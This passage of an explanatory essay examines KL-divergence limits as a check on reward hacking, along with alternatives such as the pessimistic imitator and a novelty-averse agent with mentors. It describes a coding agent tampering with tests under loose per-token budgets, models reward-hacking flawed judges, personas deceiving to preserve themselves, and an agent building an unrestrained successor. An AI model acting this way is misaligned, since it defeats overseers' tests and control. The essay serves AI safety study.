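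Exploits may also be less simple than the theorem requires. A program can specify high-reward behaviour briefly, as "search for whatever scores best", but a language model has to write out the steps. Suppose one way of tampering with a set of tests takes 200 tokens, and the base model gives each token a probability of 37%. Producing that exact text with certainty then requires a KL divergence of about 200 nats from the base model. The short description reduces this only if the model can work out the steps from it. A stronger base model probably lowers the budget an exploit needs, because it is better at predicting what a competent cheat would write.

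The teacher experiment leaves open whether a better predictor is a safer reference policy. Silence was a simple strategy that scored well, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that its high score was not what made it simple. They did confirm that an optimiser can push a base model into a simple pattern with a modest budget.

The theorem assumes that the people being imitated never do the harmful thing, and in this respect it overstates the safety of real base models. Ordinary training text contains plenty of misconduct, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that many human personas, put in an AI's position, might deceive others to preserve themselves. Greater accuracy therefore improves safety only if developers have chosen whom the model learns from or changed what it learns about AI from the text.

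In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models were KL-regularised to a purely predictive base policy. Developers who still use a KL penalty now usually measure it from an instruction-tuned model. This doesn't avoid the problem, because fine-tuning on examples is also imitation, and it covers far fewer situations than pre-training.

### What a KL limit constrains

Some people in online discussions of these limits also object that limiting KL divergence keeps a model's text natural but does little to constrain its plans. If they are right, a model under a strict limit could still exploit its reward while writing fluent text.

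A hard budget on everything an agent writes does limit the outcomes too. If the complete transcripts of two policies differ by 5 nats, and the world responds to the same text in the same way, then the distributions of outcomes differ by at most 5 nats. The earlier maximum of 41% for a one-in-a-million behaviour therefore also applies to outcomes, whether they result from one bizarre sentence or a long series of ordinary ones.

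The objection is much stronger against a limit on average divergence per token. Suppose a coding agent writes 10,000 tokens and may diverge by an average of 0.01 nats on each. A reader would hardly notice the difference in style, but the total is 100 nats. Raising the probability that the agent decides to tamper with the tests from one in a million to certainty uses only 13.8 nats, and all the code it writes after that decision can be normal.

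In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose limiting how far a policy's occupancy measure departs from that of the reference policy. An occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each situation and what it does there, while the usual penalty compares only the probabilities of actions. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and other settings, limits on occupancy gave better true reward than the usual penalty in every environment. In some environments, they found it difficult to tune the usual penalty so that it prevented exploitation and still allowed a worthwhile improvement.

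They also recommend replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which constrains the same quantity as the Rényi divergence of order 2 discussed earlier. According to their theory, the correlation between proxy and true reward across the situations the base policy visits is a more useful test than predictive accuracy for deciding whether to loosen the limit. The stronger this correlation, the less regularisation is needed. A better predictor might raise or lower the correlation, which developers can estimate by carefully checking a sample of the base model's work.

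Cohen and colleagues considered replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. This would not be an improvement. Even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of the trusted person, a limit of 0.1 lets an action that the person would never take reach a probability of 10%, whereas any finite KL budget would keep that probability at zero.

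A penalty coefficient sometimes gives little protection against reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a flawed judge with coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and with no penalty. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking in every case.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a case where the penalty did harm. Without it, training lowered the share of hacks among accepted answers by about 10 percentage points. With a coefficient of 0.3, that improvement disappeared and accuracy fell from 98% to 82%. The penalty had pulled the model back towards the base model's mixture of correct answers and hacks. Such a pull helps only if that mixture is better than the one training would otherwise reach, and a base model can predict text accurately without meeting that condition.

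### An imitator that asks for help

To fix this, Cohen and colleagues change the reference policy. A Bayesian imitator averages over its hypotheses, so an action that only one of them allows still gets some probability. Their pessimistic imitator instead keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually sum to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

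Suppose three equally plausible hypotheses about a trusted person assign these probabilities to three actions:

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Second hypothesis | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Third hypothesis | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Bayesian average | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 70% | 10% | 0% |

The pessimistic imitator asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. Suppose action C is harmful and the person would never take it. An optimiser constrained to stay close to the Bayesian average can take C with certainty with a budget of 3.4 nats, but no finite budget lets it take C if it is constrained to the pessimistic imitator instead.

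As long as the true description of the person is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any policy within a given number of nats of the imitator is therefore within the same number of nats of the person, which fixes the failure in the coin example. A hypothesis leaves the set when its plausibility falls below a threshold. By setting the threshold low enough, the designer can make the probability that the true description stays in the set forever as close to one as they like.

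Cohen and colleagues summarise the new rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". It partly restores the original hope that a better predictor would be safer. More data rules out more hypotheses, so the imitator needs less help, and the guarantee holds however much data the imitator has seen.

The first drawback is that the agent's requests for help take up human attention. Cohen and colleagues rely on an earlier result that the cube of the probability of asking, summed over all time, is finite. The requests must therefore become rarer, but possibly quite slowly. A probability that falls as one over the square root of the number of steps would satisfy this condition and still produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. In the worst case, the hypotheses disagree so much that every action gets a probability of zero and the agent can only ask.

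The second drawback is weaker performance. An agent held close to human behaviour can't fully use abilities that people lack, and Cohen and colleagues promise only "decently-superhuman performance". Nobody yet has a practical way to build the imitator, either. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

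### Caution about anything new

Ebtekar and Cohen's follow-up drops the KL limit. Their agent maximises expected reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model of the world allows for rewards as low as −L, a loss far worse than any it has seen. Long experience of good rewards makes such a loss seem very unlikely in familiar situations, but the agent has no such evidence in new ones.

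If L is 1,000, a 0.2% chance of permanent loss lowers the expected value from nearly 1 to −1. At that point a trusted mentor (a person or another AI system) takes over until the value recovers. Mentors also take control at random moments, less and less often, so the agent can learn from strategies it would not have tried.

The proof and the theorem about imitators both depend on the fact that an open-minded reasoner can't rule out simple hypotheses about new situations. This is a weakness in a Bayesian imitator, which can't rule out that people would start maximising the reward, but it protects the new agent, which can't rule out that a new event would lead to disaster.

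Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that the part of the agent that maximises reward never causes a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has done so. Each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the L needed to guard against it, and a larger L makes the agent hand over control more readily.

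Like the pessimistic imitator, this agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run, though AIXI Labs hopes to adapt such designs to language models. The agent might also build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor might be unable to stop it. The rule also doesn't distinguish harmful novelty from useful novelty. If a result requires more skill than any mentor has, the agent may never be allowed to achieve it, and such results are a large part of the reason for using a stronger model.
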